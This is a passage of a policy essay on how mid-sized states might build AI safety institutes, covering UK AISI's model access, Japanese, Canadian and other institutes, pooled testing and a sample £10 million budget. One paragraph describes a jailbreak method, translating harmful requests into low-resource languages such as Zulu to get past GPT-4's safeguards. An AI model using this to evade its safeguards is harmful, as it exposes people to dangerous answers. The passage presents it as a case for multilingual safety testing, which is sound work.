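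British law could do this most easily for work done in Britain. A regulator could inspect Google DeepMind's research in London, although Google could move some of it to California if the rules became too demanding. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the duty would again have to be tied to their British business. It would also be much harder to enforce, because AISI can't demand access to a model it doesn't know exists.

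A law on internal models would thus need to make developers tell the regulator when they have built a system above some level of capability. Mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, both on the committee's list, would help catch companies that did not. Even then, a British regulator would mostly be relying on what American companies chose to tell it about work done in the United States.

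People inside the companies are better placed to see such models. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. AISI could offer those auditors its tests and ask for the results. It would need the developer's consent, and probably Washington's, but it would not first have to find out that the model existed.

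## What other states can copy

In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told her ministers to expand the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) from about 30 people to 200, to match Britain. The Cabinet Office's draft plan that followed, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), says that in its first two years J-AISI was unable to build its own tests or evaluate models itself, and that for lack of staff and money it produced only guides for companies.

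Takaichi's order treats AISI as something a government can buy. That is largely true of its staff, computers and organisation, but much less true of its access to unreleased models, which owed a lot to timing, geography and Britain's relationship with the United States.

### What money and law can reproduce

The budget is the easiest part to copy. Japan set aside ¥8.8 billion for the expansion in a single supplementary budget, about £44 million at the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's plan. That is roughly 70% of AISI's annual budget, but the money is a one-off, and some of it pays a national laboratory to study robot safety. Hiring is slower. The plan is to have 60 staff after about a year and 100 after about three, with no date for reaching Takaichi's figure of 200.

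Hiring rules are harder to change, but a legislature or a civil-service regulator can change them. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the American centre needed to be able to recruit testers for "tours of duty" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Japan's ruling party has asked that J-AISI be allowed to pay more than civil-service rates, much as AISI does with its technical allowance.

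Until then J-AISI relies heavily on staff it shares with or borrows from other organisations. In April 2026 some of its 31 staff also held posts elsewhere, and its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. The Cabinet Office was arranging for ministries to lend 13 more officials for one or two years each. Such officials know how their ministries work, which helps J-AISI write guidance for hospitals or banks, but they leave just as they are getting good at testing.

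A state with enough money can mostly buy the computing resources it needs, since testing a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Ties to security agencies depend mostly on appointments and reporting lines. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. By the same account, the American centre had excellent technical staff but played only a peripheral part when the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. A state that copies AISI's technical capacity without its connections could easily end up with a similarly peripheral role.

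However, agencies can only contribute what they know. A country that has never built nuclear weapons has little secret information to check a model's answers about them against, but it may have a good cyber agency or a laboratory that works on dangerous pathogens.

Foreign governments can't adopt methods or act on findings that they never see. Publishing them costs almost nothing but requires political permission. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that this work had made many other countries want to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In June, by contrast, the Trump administration stopped US CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By November, the centre had still not resumed publication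 and had no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### What they cannot reproduce

Developers promised Sunak access in 2023, when no other government was asking for it in the same way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri now count similar bodies in ten other countries, many of which had British help. Each additional institute takes up more of a developer's staff time and adds another place from which a model or a secret might leak.

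Japan's AI safety institute, J-AISI, signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 to share information, develop tests and exchange views on where AI is heading. The Cabinet Office's summary of the main terms does not include access to unreleased models. Six months later, the UK's AISI was the only government body outside the United States with Mythos Preview. CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks* reports, citing The Japan Times, that the Japanese government hopes closer cooperation will bring early access.

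Developers may become more open to such requests. In September 2026 Sam Altman said that working closely with safety institutes in the US, the UK "and elsewhere in the world" would become more important as models improve, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But he named no other country and promised nothing specific.

Britain was also lucky that Google DeepMind grew up in London. A few other countries have partial equivalents, such as Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France. South Korea has several developers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the Korean science ministry's count of eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. A national institute can test these companies' models and learn from their staff, but the companies don't make the world's most capable models.

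Intelligence ties with Washington took decades to build. Canada and Australia have them as members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Britain, New Zealand and the United States. Japan and Singapore are not members and cannot join by passing a law. But the advantage is smaller than it seemed before September 2026, when the White House asked developers to make AISI wait like everyone else. Allies were not protected in June either. According to Brookings, the US government directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and the company suspended both for all users because it could not check nationality in real time.

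### Four institutes with narrower jobs

Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea have given their institutes a narrower job than AISI's. The figures below are not fully comparable, because universities and research laboratories do much of the work in Canada and Singapore.

| Institute | Where it sits | Staff | Money | One output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A government IT agency, with 12 ministries and agencies involved | 31 in April 2026 | ¥8.8 billion, one-off | Guides to evaluating and attacking AI systems |
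| Canada | The federal innovation ministry | No comparable count | C$50 million announced in June 2026 | A joint fund with AISI for alignment research |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | No comparable count | S$50 million for its host centre, announced in 2022 | Multilingual tests for the network |
| South Korea | ETRI, a state electronics laboratory | About 30 planned at launch | Part of the laboratory's funding | Korean-language tests for the network |

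Japan chose to publish guidance for industry. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) lists handbooks on data quality, AI incident response and the role of a company's chief AI officer, as well as working groups on healthcare and robotics. The institute has also begun to make its own measurements. In *JAI-Trust*, Murakami (2026) presented a project to build Japanese benchmarks for generative AI safety and security.

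Other organisations have produced much of J-AISI's technical output. The National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, which J-AISI then gave to other countries under its own name. The electronics company NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks for harmful answers. The Cabinet Office presents this reliance on others as a weakness, which it is for a government that wants to judge frontier models. But the approach seems well suited to a poorer state, because it let a handful of officials turn existing research into something foreign institutes could use.

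The July 2026 revision of Japan's national AI plan calls for a substantial expansion of J-AISI with the help of foreign agencies and developers, according to Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. Japan therefore now wants the institute to do much more than provide guidance, but has not yet given it the means to do so.

Canada chose to focus on research. Its institute, which opened in November 2024, funds a good deal of academic work, which suits a country with some of the world's best-known AI scientists. In July 2025 it and AISI launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. Japan's Cabinet Office gave the fund's size as about ¥3 billion, or £15 million.

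Narcity's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* reported that Ottawa promised the institute C$50 million (roughly £27 million) in June 2026. Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy* listed its tasks as monitoring risks, conducting technical research and evaluating AI systems. A further C$2 million for cyber defence research followed in December, days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its systems.

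Canada's ministers are also trying to create an institution that others would join, a "global technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. According to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), AI minister Evan Solomon would not say whether the board would definitely be created.

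Singapore chose to focus on languages and practical tools. Developers train and test their models mostly on English data, but Singapore's neighbours speak dozens of other languages. In late 2024, the government's technology regulator had people from nine Asian countries try to make four models produce cultural stereotypes, in English and in their own languages. Singapore's institute has since led multilingual testing in the network. Few large countries were doing this work, so a city-state could become a leader in it fairly cheaply.

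South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the country's institute a statutory basis, which the UK's AISI still lacks. The Act also puts safety duties on developers of the largest models, but its fines stop at 30 million won, about £15,000, so the institute's legal standing carries little force.

France, India and Australia have taken other approaches. France's institute, created in early 2025, coordinates existing bodies such as the national cyber security agency and the computer science institute Inria, and is not a separate legal entity. India announced a hub that would spread work among universities, and remains outside the network. IT Pro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* described the job of Australia's institute, the newest, in May 2026 as monitoring, testing and sharing information on AI's capabilities and harms. The government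 had committed A$29.9 million to it. An opinion piece that month, QOSHE's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), argued for up to A$100 million a year, which would bring Australia close to AISI's level of funding.

### The price of a full institute

A state that wants AISI's whole range of tests should expect to pay about what Britain pays. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to put US CAISI into law, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million (£75 million) a year. His bill would provide $20 million, and the centre has been operating on $10 million.

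The American centre gives some idea of what the smaller sum buys. It still tests frontier models, but Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. The companies decide what those documents include, and the centre may have reported its findings privately. Still, this contrast is some of the better evidence that AISI's money and staff affect what developers learn.

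A state that copied AISI would be seeking the kind of influence AISI has with developers, who repair safeguards before they release a model. It could spend £60 million a year and never gain that influence, because no developer has to cooperate. The spending makes most sense for a country that developers already have a reason to please, perhaps because it hosts their research laboratories or supplies parts for their chips.

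### A specialism

A narrower institute can be useful to developers without asking much of them. Safety training in one language carries over imperfectly to others, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language less common in its training data. Researchers at Brown University showed in 2023 that they could get past GPT-4's safeguards on 79% of harmful requests by translating each one into several languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 is long out of date and newer models may do much better, but someone still needs to test them.

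An attacker who doesn't speak Zulu can use a translation program, so a developer that closes a safety gap in one small language protects users far beyond the country that reported it. Few developers would pay for careful tests in a language with two million speakers, but running a test costs them very little if a government builds it and gives it away.

Sector tests work in a similar way. A health ministry knows which mistakes in a discharge letter would hurt patients, which a developer in California probably doesn't know. The results matter most to domestic hospitals, but hospitals abroad have much the same worries.

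This option can cost a few million pounds a year. J-AISI's supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 was ¥380 million, less than £2 million. Others may adopt the method, and that influence would last longer than the influence from a single repair. The state gets almost no say over hacking or loss of control unless it specialises in one of them and can find qualified staff.

### Pooled tests and the British offer

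Some tests cost a lot to build and little to repeat. Suppose a realistic practice network costs £2 million to build and £300,000 a year for each institute that uses it. Four states that each built their own would spend £9.2 million in total in the first year, compared with £3.2 million if they shared one. These figures are invented, but sharing saves money wherever construction is the main expense. It doesn't for language tests, because a test written for Norwegian can't be reused for Thai.

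Some states already cooperate through bilateral agreements. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a memorandum under which the two institutes share research findings and information on frontier models, and may exchange staff. The UK's renewed partnership with Canada goes a little further. The Cabinet Office says the two governments will develop standards that let them recognise each other's security practices, and will use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. Each state gets information it could not have gathered alone, but has to accept that its partner may withhold some, especially if a developer supplied it in confidence.

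Britain widened the invitation on 30 November 2026, when 10 Downing Street quoted Burnham as "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of AISI to other countries to help make frontier models safe. The announcement did not include a price, a list of eligible countries or a description of the service, which could be training, help with building a laboratory, or tests that AISI runs for another government.

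The first two would be valuable to a small state, particularly because AISI's software and playbook are already free. But developers gave AISI their unreleased models under their own agreements and would probably object if it passed them on, and the US government almost certainly would too. The offer also depends on roughly 100 technical staff who are already busy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned against overstretching them two weeks before Burnham spoke.

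A state that relied wholly on AISI would depend on Britain for access to the models, and Britain itself depends on American companies and their government. The state would learn a good deal but influence very little, except as one more government using British methods, and the influence would go mainly to Britain.

### Models that need nobody's consent

Any state can test open-weight models, though these are somewhat behind the frontier. The AI Security Institute estimated that they lag closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. An older estimate by Epoch AI, from October 2025, put the average lag at about three months on a general index of capability. The gap depends on what testers measure. If a state needs two months to finish its tests, its results on hacking show roughly what closed models could do six to nine months earlier.

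A government that wants to know what criminals have just acquired faces no lag if it tests an open model in the week of its release. Criminals can run such a model on their own machines, where its developer cannot watch them or cut them off, and they can remove its safeguards. Testers can remove the safeguards too, so they can measure the model's full abilities without the special version that AISI has to request from OpenAI or Anthropic.

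The computing is affordable. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it and leave some memory for running it. At an assumed rent of £2.50 per chip per hour, they would cost about £350,000 a year.

Testers learn little from open models about the filters and monitoring that surround a closed service, or about how a particular closed model behaves. A developer also cannot recall an open model after publishing it, so a tester's report may improve the next version but will not change existing copies. Testing open models therefore mostly influences decisions at home about which models hospitals and ministries choose and what the cyber agency tells businesses to prepare for. It can also have influence abroad through its methods, since a test that works on an open model usually works on a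 closed one too, and other governments can check the result themselves.

### Should they try to influence developers at all?

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks mid-sized states have been asking for the wrong thing. He thinks safety advocates try to use these states to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that this does not work. A developer that finds European rules too burdensome can ask the US government for help, and United Nations declarations cannot bind a great power that objects. He thinks such rules had their best chance when technical officials could write them quietly, and that AI is now too prominent for that.

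He also thinks the attempt does harm. It leads American politicians to associate AI safety with foreign interference, and it uses up governments' scarce goodwill in Washington on a global cause. He would rather they prepared for AI's effects at home by defending against misuse, protecting their economies, and developing defensive technology faster than the threats grow. Criminals will be drawn to rich countries with weak defences, and a state whose workers lose income to American AI companies cannot tax those companies as Washington can.

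The events of 2026 support much of Leicht's argument. Britain had the best institute in the world and still had to ask Washington to restore its access. But Leicht argues mainly against laws, treaties and threats, and AISI's record with developers does not depend on any of them. It reported flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose to fix them. His argument does not refute this modest kind of influence. His point about quiet technical work even supports the case for measurement, since officials from ten members of the network agreed on a way to test models while their political leaders disagreed about regulation.

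His objection is much more damaging to an institute that exists only to influence developers. A state with a limited budget could pay thirty people to look for flaws that a company would soon have found anyway, while its own hospitals kept running unpatched software.

Brookings starts from mid-sized states' dependence on suppliers, but its conclusions are closer to Leicht's than that suggests. It argues that these states shouldn't try to match the United States or China, because they can't, but can pool work that needs scale, including testing, and buy from one another so that no single supplier can dictate to them. They have some bargaining power because American chips depend on Dutch and Japanese equipment and on Korean memory. Brookings advises against using this as a threat, and Leicht says a state that used it to halt AI would ruin itself.

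The two differ on whether pooling is politically safe. Brookings expects American retaliation, possibly through licences for advanced chips, and thinks a coalition could prepare for it. It cites a draft State Department letter that warned partners against joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. A shared testing programme would be less likely to provoke retaliation than a shared AI industry, and the risk would be lower still inside the existing network, which includes the United States.

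Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one of the superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. An institute can help with any of these, but it is most useful for hedging. A government can't sensibly switch from an American model to a Chinese or French one unless somebody it trusts can say how they compare. That is a good reason to employ testers even if no developer listens to them, and Leicht's argument doesn't count against it.

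### Testing as an industry

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI reduce its dependence on developers by building up private testing firms in Britain. AISI would maintain Inspect as the industry's common testing tool and help write requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation body, UKAS, could then certify firms that met them, giving government departments a list of approved suppliers. The authors say the industry already supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. They cite a government estimate that it could be worth nearly £20 billion by 2030. That would require roughly twentyfold growth in a few years, so it is safer not to plan around that estimate.

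The better argument for the proposal is that a buyer has the power to set a pass mark, which AISI's evaluations lack. If the health service refuses to buy any AI system without a certificate from an approved tester, suppliers must meet the standard or lose the contract, and Parliament doesn't have to pass a law. The tests also cover products already on sale, so testers don't need early access.

In private testing, the company being tested often chooses and pays the tester, a problem accountancy has long struggled with. Having the buyer pay would help, as would publishing failed tests. If AISI promotes British testing firms, it may also be slow to criticise them. This role would take AISI beyond its present remit and need a political decision.

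Canada also plans a "Trusted AI" certificate for products, and Japan plans to have a certification scheme in place within about three years. Most small states have too little work to support a certification industry of their own. They could save money by accepting certificates from Britain, Canada or Japan, which would also spread the tests of whichever country they chose.

### Ten million pounds a year

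A hypothetical country of five million people has its own language, good universities, a competent cyber agency and no frontier developer. It is not in the Five Eyes, and its government offers £10 million a year for AI safety, slightly more than US CAISI receives.

A smaller copy of AISI would be a poor use of the money because it would have about a sixth of AISI's budget and developers would have little reason to send it unreleased models. The state would do better to start with what it can test without permission and what nobody else will test for it. The assumed cost of each member of staff is £130,000 a year, including pension and taxes.

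| Work | Staff | Pay (£m) | Other costs (£m) | Total (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing open-weight models | 14 | 1.82 | 1.20 | 3.02 |
| Tests in the national language and in hospitals | 12 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 2.36 |
| Acting on results with the cyber agency and ministries | 6 | 0.78 | 1.50 | 2.28 |
| Work with other institutes and standards bodies | 4 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Management and secure premises | 4 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.12 |
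| Reserve for urgent tests | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 40 | 5.20 | 4.80 | 10.00 |

The £1.2 million on the first line would pay to run three very large models all year at the rent assumed earlier, leaving about £150,000. The team would use Inspect and AISI's published tests from the start and write new ones only where those fell short. When a new open model came out, the team would first ask what a criminal could now do to the country's banks and hospitals.

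The language team is the state's best chance of influence abroad. It would give its tests to every developer and ask each one to report, at release, how its model performs in the national language. Some would ignore the request, but others might agree because the tests are free and refusing would look bad in a market they already serve. The hospital tests could become a condition of public contracts after a year or two, once the team knew which scores predicted problems on the wards.

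The third line is included because of Leicht's advice. Without it, the institute might publish excellent reports about weaknesses that nobody repaired. The £1.5 million would pay for specialists to fix the worst problems in a few essential services each year, though it wouldn't secure a country's computers.

The state should accept Burnham's offer and ask for specific help, such as six-month places at AISI for two of its testers and a review of its first set of tests. It should also join a pooled exercise if its partners will share results on hacking in exchange for the language work. Neither would need more staff than the four people in the table.

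The government should move money between the budget lines as circumstances change. If a frontier developer opened a laboratory in the country, a small team for pre-release testing would become worth funding. If the leading open developers stopped publishing their models, spending on the first line would achieve less each year, and the state would have to rely on allies' findings or test closed models as an ordinary customer after their release.
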